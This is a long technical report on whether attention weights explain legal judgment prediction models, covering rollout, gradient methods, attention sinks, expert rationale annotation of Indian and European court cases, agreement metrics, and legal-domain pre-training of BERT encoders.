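A heatmap of the marker's weights in layer 2 would highlight "appeal", even though the vector at that position already consists mostly of "dismissed". If attention were the only operation, the share of "dismissed" in the marker's final vector would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.73, and the share of "appeal" only 0.10.

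Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. After the first layer, a token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total influence on its vector. After the last layer, the median was 10.7%, and for 30% of tokens some other token had more influence. A simple linear transformation was still enough to identify 93% of tokens from their final vectors. A heatmap that labels each vector with its original word therefore has some basis, but it leaves out what the vector has taken from other words.

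Brunner and colleagues also proved that the weights are not unique for passages of more than about 64 tokens, the length of the value vectors in BERT's heads. Keeping a head's output the same imposes at most 64 conditions on a token's weights, and making them add up to 1 imposes one more. In a chunk of 128 tokens, this leaves at least 63 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof does not account for how the network computes its weights from short key vectors, which restricts the weights it can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made much the same objection to detached pooling weights.

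### Large weights on uninformative tokens

In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention weight falls on separators, the markers that end each passage, though a typical input of 128 tokens contains only two. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to separators when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns attend mostly to a separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's output.

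Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found out how such large weights can have so little effect. A head's output for token *i* is

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is token *j*'s value vector after the head's output transformation. They propose measuring a token's contribution by the length of the whole term, ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of by the weight. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8. For separators, weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they largely cancelled out. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors, though not higher weights.

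Generative language models have a similar pattern, called an attention sink. In LLaMA and other models, the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Each token in these models can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes the first token a natural place for surplus weight, because every later token can draw on it and it never takes in their content. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2 to three interacting components. Other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of these components, so there is no single cause.

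Sinks may not be inert. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the value vectors of sink tokens tend to point in the opposite direction to those of meaningful tokens. It also set the first token's value vector to zero in most layers of a Llama model, and concluded that sinks suppress noise from weakly weighted tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument that sinks encode information about the whole input. If either view is right, deleting the sink from a heatmap and rescaling the other weights would misrepresent the computation.

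### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace weights back to the input. For attention rollout, they average the heads in each layer *l* to get one matrix Aₗ, average that with the identity matrix *I* to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results:

Âₗ = 0.5 Aₗ + 0.5 I

Rₗ = Âₗ Rₗ₋₁, with R₁ = Â₁

Attention flow uses the same adjusted matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. It computes the maximum flow between a token's final vector and each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. The table shows the results of both methods for the three-token example. Flow values need not add up to 1.

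| Method | Marker | "appeal" | "dismissed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 weights only | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Both layers, no residual connection | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Attention rollout | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Attention flow | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rollout with 0.2 A + 0.8 I | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Whether "appeal" or "dismissed" ranks higher depends on how much the residual connection contributes, and rollout assumes it contributes half. In a follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured this contribution. Based on BERT's attention weights alone, other tokens supply an average of 97.1% of a token's new vector. Rollout's assumption reduces this to 48.6%, and the measured figure, which includes the residual connection and layer normalisation, is 18.8%. The last row of the table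 is closer to the measured figure.

The 18.8% figure seems to conflict with the strong mixing that Brunner and colleagues found. One reason is that Brunner and colleagues measured the size of each token's influence and then added the sizes, while Kobayashi and colleagues measured the size of the combined influence, in which opposing contributions cancel. The 18.8% also applies to a single layer, and mixing accumulates over 12 layers. Neither number is wrong, but estimates of "contribution" depend heavily on how it is defined. The 2021 analysis also leaves out the feed-forward networks.

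Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared each word's score with the effect of blanking that word out. In the final layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw weights from the first layer, before much mixing has happened, did about as well at 0.69.

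The improvement almost vanished on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In the final layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This result is more relevant to legal models, which also use a pre-trained encoder fine-tuned for classification, though the test covered only 100 short texts.

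Rollout also estimates contributions regardless of which class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies it to images, notes. For a legal model, it would produce the same heatmap whether it was explaining "accept" or "reject". It also transfers poorly to generative models, as Abnar and Zuidema had warned. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and used it to locate the evidence for answers in a text. Its mean average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures how the output changes.

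### Adding gradients

Weighting by vector length corrects for the size of the value vectors, but it doesn't distinguish between outcomes either. Gradients do. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight. With *L* layers and *H* heads, the scores for outcome *k* are

Mₖ = (1 / LH) Σₗ Σₕ Aₗₕ ∘ ReLU(Gₖₗₕ)

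where *G* is the table of gradients, ∘ multiplies matching entries, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A separator with a large weight and almost no gradient drops out, and "accept" and "reject" get different heatmaps. The method discards evidence against the outcome, however, and a gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. It also still credits a mixed vector to the word at its position. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) goes further on that point by combining the gradients with relevance scores that it traces back through the network, and by adding the identity matrix for residual connections.

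*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) builds these products into Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the groups it could join. For text, the usual approach treats words as players and defines a group's payoff as the model's output when all other words are masked. SHAP, a popular implementation, therefore has to run the model many times. The paper instead defines the payoff using Mₖ, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

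The comparison of methods used BERT models fine-tuned for film reviews (IMDB) and news topics (AG News). Better explanations have higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency.

| Method | IMDB comprehensiveness | IMDB sufficiency | AG News comprehensiveness | AG News sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Marker's attention weights | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
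| Grad-SAM | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.086 | 0.201 |
| Marker's weights × gradients | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

Raw attention weights from the opening marker are clearly better than random scores, and multiplying them by gradients improves them on every measure. SHAP is better still on three of the four, but it has a built-in advantage because it scores words by masking them and both measures also work by masking.

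Game theory contributes little to the best attention-based version. That version's payoff is a plain sum over words, so each word's Shapley value is just its own term in the sum, as Eggen and colleagues point out. It seems to improve on Grad-SAM because it uses only the marker's weights, and the classifier reads the marker's vector. More generally, a Shapley value divides up whatever payoff someone has defined, so it is only as faithful as that definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that all attribution scores are meaningful only relative to such assumptions.

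*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns how far to rely on each attention head in a language model. It deletes random groups of tokens from training examples, measures the effect on the model's output, and uses the results to fit one coefficient per head. For new text, it combines the heads' weights using these coefficients, without further deletions. The results were about as accurate as running deletions for every example and took several times less computation, even where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate. This is good evidence that self-attention weights contain information about influence, although it took experiments on the model to find out which heads to trust.

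### Removing heads

Other work intervenes on attention heads instead of displaying their weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes the main techniques: setting a head's output to zero, replacing it with its average over a dataset (which avoids values the model doesn't normally encounter), or learning during training which heads the model can do without. The review reports that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for a task, and that removing many heads can do little harm.

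*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared 12 ways to identify attention heads that do nothing. On average, more than 12% of heads were inactive, and removing them kept accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, within 1% of the original. Measuring the size of a head's output identified inactive heads that scores based on attention weights alone missed. Looking only for heads with a first-token sink missed more than 7% of inactive heads.

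These experiments are hard to interpret because heads can be redundant. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five heads in each model that most strongly showed a known pattern of drawing on whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. This had little effect in the larger GPT-2 models because other heads compensated. So a model may use a head even if disabling it has little effect. A large effect shows that the head matters, but not that the tokens it weights most heavily are the reason for a prediction.

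### Moving the attention

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights themselves. They studied articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers believe help generative models retain context. They added a constant to these tokens' scores before the softmax, in every head and layer. If attention to these tokens drives the model's use of context, increasing that attention should help the model use context better.

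At the strongest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. In OPT-1.3B, for example, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Performance mostly did not follow:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 1.6 points better on average at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40–90 |

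Yet inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not how much attention they receive.

The experiment has important limits. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and they used only two seeds for the LLaMA models. They also used the same constant in every head, a crude intervention that could help in some heads and hurt in others. The result counts against treating average attention as a measure of importance, but the experiment didn't test whether a particular heatmap explains a particular prediction.

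Their other main argument is weaker. They report that how quickly a model's attention falls with distance does not predict how often it retrieves the right name from among four. But at a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, which retrieved the name in 10% of trials, by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which retrieved it in 58.5%, and by 82% in OPT-1.3B, which retrieved it in 84%. The model that kept the most attention did best, as one would expect if attention mattered. But we can't settle the question from three models that also differ in size and design.

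### Two kinds of weights in one legal model

Paul and colleagues' model for Indian appeals uses both self-attention, inside BERT, and attention in a pooling layer that combines chunks of the document. Evidence about one kind doesn't carry over to the other. BERT tends to put weight on separators, but that doesn't show that the pooling layer has a sink too. One of the chunks could act as a sink, since the pooling weights must also add up to 1, but this would need to be checked separately.

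Some of the corrections don't carry over either. Weighting by vector length makes sense for chunks too. But rollout cannot trace the pooling weights back to individual words, because the LSTM between the encoder and the pooling layer has no attention weights to multiply. Gradients pass through the LSTM, so a developer could use them to connect the outcome to both sets of weights.

If the pooling weights fall on the chunks that legal experts marked, this doesn't show which words the encoder relied on within those chunks. Further pre-training on legal text changes the encoder directly, but researchers add the pooling layer only at fine-tuning, so pre-training can affect the chunk weights only through the vectors that the pooling layer receives and learns to score.

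## What did the legal experts mark, and how is a model compared with them?

Five legal experts predicted the outcomes of 56 Indian judgments and marked the sentences that explained their predictions. They largely agreed on the outcomes but marked quite different amounts of text. To compare a model with the experts, researchers convert the marked text into one number per chunk of the judgment and measure how far these numbers are from the model's attention weights. Different measures can rank the same models differently, so a score is hard to interpret without baselines.

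### Fifty-six Indian judgments

In *ILDC for CJPE*, Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) gave 56 judgments from their test set to a law professor and students at a national law school in India. They call this set ILDC-expert. The judgments averaged about 2,900 tokens and lacked the final decision. Each of the five experts worked alone on all 56, predicting whether the court had accepted the appeal and marking the sentences they thought explained their prediction. The court had accepted the appeal in 29 cases.

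The experts could also rank the marked sentences. Rank 1 was for sentences that led immediately to the decision, rank 2 for those that contributed to it, rank 3 for those showing that the court disagreed with a lower court or tribunal, and rank 4 or below for essential facts. The scale therefore mixes a sentence's importance with its function in the judgment.

| Expert | Correct outcomes, of 56 | Accuracy | Marking |
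|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 94.6% | Broad |
| 2 | 51 | 91.1% | Sparing |
| 3 | 55 | 98.2% | Broad |
| 4 | 50 | 89.3% | Broad |
| 5 | 54 | 96.4% | Sparing |

The experts were wrong in 17 of their 280 predictions, so in those cases their markings explain an outcome that the court did not reach. Malik and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to different readings of the legal language. For example, a sentence in one judgment appears to refer to the court's acceptance of an earlier appeal. The court rejected the current appeal, which asked for a review of that decision.

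### Broad and sparing marking

Any two experts predicted the same outcome in 86% to 95% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people, was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

For the marked passages, Malik and colleagues mainly report ROUGE-L, a measure for evaluating machine-written summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts. Pairs of experts scored between about 0.61 and 0.87.

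Part of that range may reflect how much each expert marked. Suppose one expert marks 200 words and another marks only 100 of those words. The shared text is all of the shorter marking and half of the longer one, so the usual ROUGE-L score is 0.67. Overlap-Min, which divides the shared text by the shorter marking, would be 1, and Overlap-Max, which divides it by the longer marking, would be 0.5. Experts 2 and 4 had an Overlap-Min of 0.91, the highest value that Malik and colleagues report for any pair on any measure, so nearly everything in the shorter of their markings was also in the longer one.

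Experts 1, 3 and 4 looked for all the reasons behind a decision, both substantive (which legal provisions apply) and procedural (such as whether a lower court had jurisdiction). They differed from one another mostly in whether they included factual sentences. Experts 2 and 5 often marked only the minimum reasoning that led to the judgment, and did not always cover both kinds of reason. Neither group was clearly better at predicting outcomes. The two groups seem to have answered slightly different questions, one about everything that supports a decision and the other about what is enough to justify it. Jain and Wallace disagreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter about a similar choice for heatmaps.

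ROUGE-L also doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two people who each marked a random half of a judgment would share a good deal of text, and some of their remaining words would also match because legal phrases recur. The scores therefore show that the experts' markings overlapped, but not how much more than random markings would have.

### European cases and the court's own references

The other main source of expert markings is the European Court of Human Rights, where applicants allege that a state has violated articles of the European Convention. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of about 11,000 of the court's cases. Their models take as input only the numbered paragraphs that state the facts, and predict which articles the applicant alleges were violated. The dataset also contains rationales,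 which are sets of passages offered as the reason for an outcome or, here, an allegation.

One legal expert marked the "gold" rationales for 50 test cases. Chalkidis and colleagues chose cases with 15 to 35 paragraphs and allegations under Articles 2, 3, 5 or 6, which cover the right to life, the ban on torture, and the rights to liberty and a fair trial. Applying these articles depends more on the facts than applying most others, so the sample is probably easier than the full dataset. The expert first chose the articles the applicant should have invoked, then the paragraphs that clearly indicated those allegations. The chosen articles matched the real allegations with an F1 score of 92.3%, and the rationales contained 36% of the paragraphs on average.

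A program, not an annotator, collected the larger set of "silver" rationales. It records the paragraphs of facts that the court refers back to in its decision, with a phrase such as "see paragraphs 2 and 4". Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, count 2,770 cases with silver rationales and consider them less reliable than the gold ones. Silver rationales usually contain fewer paragraphs than the expert would choose, and the court cites some of those paragraphs for technical reasons, for example one stating that a national court did not accept the applicant's allegations.

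Silver rationales may still be good enough for comparing methods. On the 50 cases with both kinds of rationale, Chalkidis and colleagues' main measure ranked their methods in the same order whichever kind was used. But the methods' scores were close and varied considerably between training runs. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, later added more expert annotations to the validation and test parts of an existing benchmark of the court's cases.

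The European and Indian markings cover different material. The European annotators chose among facts, while the Indian experts could also mark the court's reasoning, including sentences that nearly state the decision. A model might find this reasoning much more easily than the important facts, so a better match on Indian judgments would not necessarily mean that the model is better at identifying what matters in law.

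### Why lawyers choose different passages

If only one expert annotates a case, we can't tell how much the rationale depends on that expert. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) therefore had two specialists in European human rights law annotate the same 40 cases. One had worked at the court as a case lawyer, and the other was a visiting professor who had spent three months there as a trainee. Both also co-wrote the paper. For each article allegedly violated, they predicted whether the court had found a violation and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. The annotations cover 76 case-article pairs.

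Xu and colleagues measured agreement word by word with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words that the two experts both highlighted or both skipped, and pₑ is the share expected if they had marked the same amounts at random. The mean was 0.24, and individual pairs ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

The average case in the dataset had 2,764 words, of which one expert highlighted 485 and the other 373. If they had chosen those words at random, they would have agreed on 74% of all words, counting those that both left unmarked, and both would have highlighted about 65. A kappa of 0.24 corresponds to agreement on 80% of words, with about 150 highlighted by both. These figures are approximate because Xu and colleagues excluded common function words from the calculation, but they show why raw agreement is misleading when most of the text is unmarked.

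Xu and colleagues then tested which features of a case were associated with lower agreement. The clearest problem was incomplete information about the allegations. Agreement was significantly lower when the court's database had omitted the allegation, as it often does with secondary ones, and when the case involved Article 6, which has many sub-parts. Mean kappa was 0.15 or less in both groups, compared with at least 0.26 for the remaining pairs. Cases with more paragraphs also had lower agreement (a correlation of −0.27), and the experts had said that excessive detail and repeated descriptions made annotation harder.

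More surprisingly, agreement was higher where the judges had split (0.34) than where they were unanimous (0.22), perhaps because later case law had settled the issue by the time of the annotation. Agreement also seemed to be higher when the two experts predicted different outcomes. The experts said they may have chosen the same facts but interpreted them differently.

The paper describes the coding of that last variable inconsistently, and one of the descriptions would reverse the result. Judging from the averages, the group with higher agreement contained only about ten of the 76 pairs. These are much more likely to be the pairs where the experts differed on the outcome, since otherwise the experts would have agreed on only ten outcomes. The weaker associations are tentative because Xu and colleagues ran seven tests on a small sample in which many pairs came from the same case.

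Annotation rules also affect what counts as a match. Xu and colleagues told the experts to mark a repeated fact only once, unless the repetition itself mattered legally, so a model that relied on the second mention would seem not to match their annotations. The expert in Chalkidis and colleagues' study noted that part of a rationale could be enough to justify an allegation, so a model can miss marked paragraphs and still give a convincing explanation.

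A lawyer can instead judge the model's passages directly, which allows for several good rationales in one case. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), one expert and two automatic methods each extracted rationales from ten European cases. A second expert saw only the 30 resulting sets of passages and assessed whether each supported the outcome and was sufficient to conclude that there had been a violation. This approach requires new expert work for every method tested, whereas researchers can reuse a fixed set of markings.

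### Turning marked text into a distribution

To compare the pooling weights with the experts' markings, Paul and colleagues convert the markings into the same form, with one share per chunk. They first label each token 1 if it lies in a marked passage and 0 otherwise. If mᵢ is the number of marked tokens in chunk *i*, the expert's share for that chunk is

qᵢ = mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ

If an expert marked no tokens in the first of four chunks, 10 in the second, 30 in the third and 60 in the fourth, the distribution q would be (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

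The calculation ignores the ranks, so these shares measure only how much text the expert marked. Suppose an expert marks a decisive sentence of 20 tokens with rank 1 and a factual passage of 100 tokens with rank 4. If they are in different chunks, the factual passage gets 83% of the distribution and the decisive sentence gets 17%. A model that concentrated on the decisive sentence would appear to match this expert badly.

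The distribution also depends slightly on the model. Encoders with different vocabularies split the text into different tokens, so their chunk boundaries differ, and a marked sentence may fall into one chunk for one model and two for another.

### KL divergence on a small example

Paul and colleagues compare the two distributions using the KL divergence KL(q ‖ p), where *q* is the expert's distribution and *p* is the model's attention weights. Each chunk adds qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ), so chunks where the expert marked nothing add zero. The table gives these terms for the four-chunk example, using natural logarithms.

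| Chunk | Expert | Model A | Term | Uniform | Term | Model B | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| KL divergence | | | **0.17** | | **0.49** | | **0.65** |

Lower is better, so Model A is closest to the expert. Model B scores worse than uniform weights, which are equal for every chunk, even though it puts 95% of its weight on the chunk that the expert marked most. It scores badly because its weight on chunk 3 is only a tenth of the expert's share. KL divergence in this direction rises steeply when a model gives almost no weight to a chunk the expert marked, and extra weight elsewhere does little to offset that. A model with sharply concentrated attention can therefore score badly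 even if it gives the most weight to the most important passage.

The reverse direction, KL(p ‖ q), is infinite for every model whenever an expert leaves a chunk unmarked, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. For Model A, the first chunk would add 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0). Replacing the expert's zero with a small number makes the result finite but arbitrary. With 0.001, Model A's first chunk adds 0.46, and with 0.000001 it adds 1.15. Paul and colleagues do not state the direction, but their scores are finite, so they must have put the expert's distribution first or replaced the zeros.

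Even the name of the measure can be ambiguous. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) reviewed research on predicting where people look in pictures, and found at least two measures called "Kullback–Leibler divergence", whose scores are not comparable. One compares the predicted map with the map of where people looked, much as Paul and colleagues compare attention with markings. The other compares the predicted values at places where people looked with the values at places where they did not.

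### Other ways to measure agreement

Overlap scores compare two sets of passages. The Jaccard score, for example, is the amount of text in both sets divided by the amount in at least one. Attention gives every chunk some weight, so researchers must choose a cut-off above which a chunk counts as selected, and the score depends on that choice. The result also depends on which overlap score they use. Malik and colleagues selected sentences by occlusion, which hides a passage and measures how the prediction changes. The selected sentences' agreement with Expert 4 was 0.83 by Overlap-Min but 0.32 by Jaccard.

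R-Precision avoids the arbitrary cut-off. If the expert marked *k* paragraphs, the researcher takes the model's *k* highest-ranked paragraphs and calculates the share that the expert marked. Chalkidis and colleagues use this measure, averaged over cases as mean R-Precision, because their methods select different numbers of paragraphs. The measure doesn't reflect how the weight is divided among the top paragraphs, and it gives the model some advantage because the number of paragraphs is set to match the expert's.

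Rank correlation compares two complete orderings. Jain and Wallace used one version, Kendall's τ. Another is Spearman's coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. Staliūnaitė and colleagues use both to compare paragraph scores with silver rationales. But a silver rationale only divides paragraphs into two groups, so most of its ranks are tied. If the court referred to 31% of the paragraphs, even a model that ranked all of those above all the others would have a Spearman coefficient of only about 0.8.

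The table shows several measures for the four-chunk example. Jain and Wallace used one of them, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), to compare sets of attention weights. It stays finite when one distribution contains zeros. The precision calculation assumes that ties are broken at random.

| Weights | KL(q ‖ p), lower is better | JSD, lower is better | Spearman, higher is better | Precision at 3 chunks, higher is better |
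|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 0.49 | 0.14 | Undefined | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Model A is best on every measure. Model B is worse than uniform weights by KL divergence but better by JSD and precision. The right measure depends on how the heatmap will be used. KL divergence suits a user who wants the heatmap to cover everything the expert marked. For finding the main passage quickly, Model B would be more useful than uniform weights.

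### The baselines a score needs

Uniform attention is the simplest baseline, and its KL divergence from the expert has a simple form. For *n* chunks it is

KL(q ‖ uniform) = log n − H(q), where H(q) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

H(q) is the entropy, which rises as the expert's marks are spread more evenly. In a judgment of 24 chunks, uniform attention scores 0.69 against an expert who marks 12 chunks equally and 2.08 against one who marks only three. A model may therefore appear to agree better with Expert 4 than with Expert 2 only because Expert 4 marked more. Judgment length can also affect the score, so researchers should compare each score with the uniform score for the same expert and judgment.

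Chalkidis and colleagues include a comparable baseline of randomly chosen paragraphs, which had a mean R-Precision of 35.1% on the gold rationales, close to the 36% of paragraphs that the expert marked. Their best method scored 53.6%, which is 18.5 percentage points above that baseline.

The second baseline should use position alone. Model A's weights in the example are in the ratio 1:2:3:4, and a rule that ignored the text and gave later chunks more weight could produce the same ratio. Its score of 0.17 is therefore no evidence that it recognised anything legally important. This matters in practice for Indian judgments because Malik and colleagues found the highest attention weights near the end, where they also expect most of the court's rationale to appear. For a fair baseline, a researcher could average the experts' distributions by relative position over some judgments and test that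 fixed profile on others.

Image research has long used a baseline of this kind, such as the "center prior" in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), which scores each point in a picture only by its distance from the middle. The paper also uses one person's gaze to predict where everyone else looks. That prediction reflects the particular picture, but it covers few places and so scores worse than the center prior on KL divergence. Using one lawyer's sparse markings to predict other lawyers' markings would have the same disadvantage.

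The third baseline compares experts with one another, but KL divergence can be infinite even when two experts nearly agree. For example, a second expert's distribution of (0, 0, 0.4, 0.6) is close to the first expert's (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6), but the divergence is infinite because the second expert marked nothing in chunk 2. The JSD between them is 0.04, which puts the second expert slightly closer to the first than Model A, at 0.05. Researchers could use JSD throughout, or compare each expert with the combined markings of the other four, which would leave fewer chunks empty. Paul and colleagues report no scores for the uniform, position-only or expert-against-expert baselines.

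Agreement between experts gives a scale for judging the models' scores, although a model could score higher by being closer to the experts' average than individual experts are to one another. Xu and colleagues tested six models using integrated gradients, which scores words by adding up the prediction's gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The models' mean kappa with either expert was between 0.09 and 0.12, at most about half the 0.24 between the two experts. The models that were also given the text of the relevant article predicted violations better than the others, but agreed with the experts no better.

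## Does pre-training on Indian law bring attention closer to Indian legal experts?

Paul and colleagues found that further pre-training on Indian legal text brought attention weights closer to the experts' markings, slightly for one model and considerably for another. This only partly answers the question, because both models had already learned from foreign legal text, and a third model that learned from Indian text alone matched the experts about as well as one of the foreign models.

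### Two models trained on foreign law

The two starting models, LegalBERT and CaseLawBERT, have the same size and design as BERT's base version but differ in training text, vocabulary and training time. Chalkidis and colleagues trained LegalBERT from scratch on 12 GB of text and built a new vocabulary from it. The text came from about 451,000 documents, which include 178,000 pieces of EU and UK legislation, 197,000 court decisions (mostly American) and 76,000 American contracts. Training took a million steps, each of which adjusted the network's parameters using 256 passages.

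Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) introduced CaseLawBERT in *When Does Pretraining Help?* They took BERT, already trained for a million steps on general text, and trained it for another million on 3.4 million American court decisions (37 GB), keeping its general vocabulary.

Chalkidis and colleagues' published examples give an idea of what legal pre-training changes. In one, the models predict the hidden word "torture" in a sentence from a European human rights case about a man who suffers "treatment amounting to torture" in custody. BERT gives "torture" a probability of 0.32, and LegalBERT gives it 1.00 after rounding. LegalBERT can also be more confident when it is wrong. When the hidden word is "bovine", in a sentence of EU law about registering bovine animals, LegalBERT's first choice is "live", with a probability of 0.67, and BERT's is "farm", with 0.25.

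### Adding Indian legal text

Indian judgments are in English, but they contain local words such as "daroga" (constable) and "lathi" (stick). Many older ones were scanned from paper, and their text has missing spaces and stray page numbers. Paul and colleagues hoped that a model would handle such text better if it was pre-trained on a lot of it.

They collected about 5.4 million documents, or 27 GB of text, and automatically removed some of the noise left by scanning. The corpus contains judgments from the Supreme Court, 26 High Courts and two District Courts, and 1,113 Acts of the central government. Most of the judgments date from 1950 to 2019, with far more from recent decades. The Supreme Court portion therefore covers the same court and nearly the same period as the ILDC judgments later used to test the models.

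Paul and colleagues used 90% of the judgments for training and held back 10%. They trained LegalBERT and CaseLawBERT for 300,000 more steps each, producing InLegalBERT and InCaseLawBERT. They also trained a new model, CustomInLawBERT, from scratch.

| Model | Starting point | Legal text in pre-training | Vocabulary | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT | Random values | EU, UK, US | LegalBERT's | 1,000,000 |
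| InLegalBERT | LegalBERT | EU, UK, US, India | LegalBERT's | 1,300,000 |
| CaseLawBERT | BERT | US | BERT's | 2,000,000 |
| InCaseLawBERT | CaseLawBERT | US, India | BERT's | 2,300,000 |
| CustomInLawBERT | Random values | India | New, Indian | 700,000 |

The new vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, as many as BERT's, and was built from a tenth of the Indian training text. A model splits any word missing from its vocabulary into fragments, so "daroga" may be several tokens in one model and one in another.

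Pre-training used BERT's two original tasks, gap-filling and next-passage prediction, with small changes. For gap-filling, the program selected 15% of the tokens, always taking whole words, and the network had to predict them. The program replaced 80% of these tokens with a blank and 10% with random tokens, and left the rest unchanged. For next-passage prediction, the second passage directly followed the first in half of the pairs. In the rest, it came from elsewhere in the same document, so the network could rarely find the answer from subject matter alone. Neither task uses the outcome of a case or any indication of which passages matter.

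### Fit to Indian text and prediction of appeals

Paul and colleagues first checked how well each model filled gaps in the Indian text they had held back. Their measure, perplexity, depends on the probabilities pᵢ that a model gives to the *n* correct tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

A model's perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when it gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. If it gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

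They then fine-tuned every model on the appeal task, using the roughly 35,000 cases of the larger ILDC corpus. They kept the same hierarchical design around each encoder, with 128-token chunks, an LSTM and pooling attention. They also tested the encoders on finding the relevant statutes for a case and on labelling each sentence of a judgment by its function, such as facts, arguments or the reasons for the ruling. The table gives perplexity and, for each task, macro-F1 (the unweighted mean of the classes' F1 scores) in percent.

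| Encoder | Perplexity | Appeals, India | Statutes, India | Convention articles, Europe | Sentence functions, India | Sentence functions, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25.8 | 71.1 | 59.1 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 59.5 |
| LegalBERT | 7.1 | 78.2 | 63.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| InLegalBERT | 5.3 | 83.1 | 64.6 | 75.9 | 69.0 | 61.5 |
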